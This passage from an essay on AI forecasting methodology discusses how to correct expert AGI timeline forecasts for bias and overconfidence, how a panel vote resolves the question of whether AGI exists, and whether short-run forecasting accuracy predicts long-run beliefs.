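| Too narrow | 24% | 42% | 58% | 76% |
| Too narrow and early | 16% | 31% | 47% | 66% |
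| Too narrow and late | 34% | 53% | 69% | 84% |
| Too narrow and early, but 80% by 2100 is right | 16% | 31% | 49% | 80% |

The stretch alone changes little, but the result depends heavily on the direction of the shift. With linear interpolation between the stated points, the overall median is about 2057. It moves to 2071 if the panel's forecasts are early and to 2048 if they are late.

The last row applies the correction only to the conditional dates. It nearly matches the third row until 2065, but differs by 14 percentage points at 2100. A record of near-term milestones is not enough to determine which version is right. It may show that experts expect things too soon, but that is a different mistake from overestimating the chance that something will ever happen.

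The stretch should also match the kind of forecast. LEAP's published quartiles are medians of individual answers, so they describe a typical panelist's uncertainty and leave out the disagreement between panelists that Murphy and colleagues measured. A curve that averaged the panelists' probabilities would already include that disagreement, so applying the typical panelist's stretch could make the curve too wide.

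Panelists may have partly corrected the shift too. In mid-2025 and again in the eighth wave, LEAP asked 264 experts and superforecasters to rate AI's likely impact by 2040 on a ten-level scale. The average expected level rose from 7.86 to 8.06 among experts and from 7.50 to 7.89 among superforecasters. The question wasn't about dates, but the increases suggest that the panel had responded to fast progress. If so, any bias estimated from its 2025 forecasts might be too large for its 2026 forecasts.

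### When a panel decides whether AGI exists

LEAP defines AGI as a commercially available system that outperforms the 90th-percentile professional on at least 90% of the useful non-physical tasks in each primarily non-physical occupation. The system can cost at most five times as much to run as equivalent human labour. No test covers all of this, so the question resolves when more than half of the panelists agree that AGI exists.

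Having a panel decide prevents a dispute over definitions from leaving the question open forever, but it adds a second source of error. An expert must forecast both the technology and the panel's opinion of it. If a system meets the definition in 2045 and most panelists accept this only in 2048, an expert who correctly dated the technology will look three years early. The panel's membership will also change over the decades, and a later panel might read the definition differently.

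In a question about progress by 2030, LEAP asked what share of panelists would say that a slow, moderate or rapid scenario best matched reality, and at first presented the average answers as probabilities. Critics raised a related objection, that an expected vote share is not a probability. A forecaster who is certain that 60% of the panel will choose "rapid" would answer 60%, and so might one who sees a 60% chance that everybody will. LEAP later changed its wording. The AGI question avoids this confusion because forecasters give the probability of a majority, but they are still forecasting a vote.

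Some evidence supports using other people's judgments. In *Reciprocal Scoring*, Karger, Monrad and colleagues (2021) randomly assigned some forecasters to predict other forecasters' answers. Those assigned to do this were as accurate as people predicting outcomes that could be checked objectively, and both groups beat a control group. This supports rewarding forecasters for predicting their peers when no outcome is available, but it doesn't show that people can predict how a panel will vote decades later.

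### The case for carrying errors over to AGI

Near-term milestones and AGI share some causes, including computing power, investment and better algorithms. If experts underestimate how fast these advance, their forecasts for both will probably be too late. Recent errors have also tended to repeat. ESPAI's respondents, the XPT's forecasters and LEAP's panelists all expected several advances in language or mathematics later than they came.

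Social science forecasters show a similar consistency. DellaVigna and Vivalt (2025), in *Forecasting Social Science*, examined forecasts for 100 projects and found that people overestimated treatment effects on average. People who were accurate about one study also tended to be accurate about others. An analyst could reasonably use such a record to correct the next forecast of a treatment effect. But these forecasts all covered one type of question, and AGI differs from a benchmark score much more than one social science experiment differs from another.

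### The case against

Even if the errors do carry over, the analyst has to decide in what units. Suppose a panel gives milestones a median wait of four years, and they typically arrive in three. Applied to LEAP's conditional median of 2050, the same error could mean several things:

| What stays the same | Corrected median |
|---|---|
| Error in years (one year late) | 2049 |
| Error as a ratio (a quarter sooner) | 2044 |
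| Error in standard deviations of log time | 2040 |

The last row assumes a standard deviation of 0.5 in log time for the near milestones. The early half of LEAP's AGI distribution implies about 0.9, so the same standardised error means a larger proportional error in time. Short-term forecasts can't show which of the three rules is right, because they differ mainly at long horizons.

*Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* raises further objections. AGI is a single event that hasn't happened, so nobody has a track record of forecasting it. People who are well calibrated on precise short-term questions may be badly calibrated on vague long-term ones. AI systems' uneven abilities also make progress hard to interpret. A system that outperforms people in 80% of domains could be very close to AGI or very far from it, depending on what the other 20% require.

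LEAP's definition of AGI makes this problem worse because it covers every primarily non-physical occupation. A benchmark forecast usually concerns the best score any system achieves, but the date of AGI depends on the occupation that AI masters last. Experts could predict most advances too late and still predict AGI too early if AI takes much longer to master a few occupations.

Forecasts can also affect when AGI arrives. Early dates may attract money and talent that speed up development, or provoke regulation that slows it. An AGI forecast is also harder to check than a long-range forecast of atmospheric carbon dioxide concentration, which Open Philanthropy gives as an example of a precise prediction, because there is no simple measurement of AGI. Nor is there a long series of similar events on which to base the forecast.

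Evidence from epidemics suggests the stretch may carry over better than the shift. *How well did experts and laypeople forecast the size of the COVID-19 pandemic?* found that fewer than half of the outcomes fell within experts' 75% intervals. Infections and deaths were higher than most experts had predicted, whereas the 2014 Ebola outbreak was less severe than predicted. Shifting the COVID-19 forecasts down because of Ebola would have made them worse, but widening them would have helped, since the ranges were too narrow both times. Two outbreaks can't establish a rule, but they are a reason to apply a modest stretch to AGI forecasts and treat any shift as one scenario among several.

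### Short-run accuracy and long-run beliefs

The XPT offers the most direct comparison between near-term accuracy and beliefs about the distant future. The Forecasting Research Institute compared participants' accuracy on the 38 resolved questions with their forecasts of risks to humanity by 2100. The correlations were all close to zero, and none was statistically significant.

This result is evidence against settling disputes about long-run risk by adopting the views of the best short-run forecasters, because those forecasters had no distinctive view. It doesn't show that their long-run forecasts are wrong or that skill disappears at long horizons. Nobody knows the outcomes for 2100, so the result only compares short-run accuracy with long-run opinions.

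The correlation also doesn't test whether a bias shared by all participants carries over from near-term AI milestones to AGI. If every participant dated both 30% too late, the same correction would work for both, but the correlation would still be zero because participants wouldn't differ in their bias. The accuracy scores also combined forecasts about AI with forecasts about bioweapons, energy and nuclear weapons, and didn't record whether forecasts were early or late. Someone who was too pessimistic about AI and too optimistic about hydrogen could have an average score.

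The test may also have been too weak to detect a real relationship. With few resolved questions, luck explains much of the difference in people's scores. If only a fifth of the variation reflected lasting skill, a true correlation of 0.3 between skill and long-run beliefs would appear as about 0.13. A sample of 169 people would miss a correlation that small more often than not.

More of the XPT's questions resolve in 2030, including whether the philosopher Nick Bostrom affirms by then that AGI exists. Superforecasters gave this a 1% chance and domain experts 9%. If he affirms it, the result will favour the experts' forecast by nine to one. If he doesn't, it will favour the superforecasters' forecast by only about 1.09 to one, which would barely help to decide between them.
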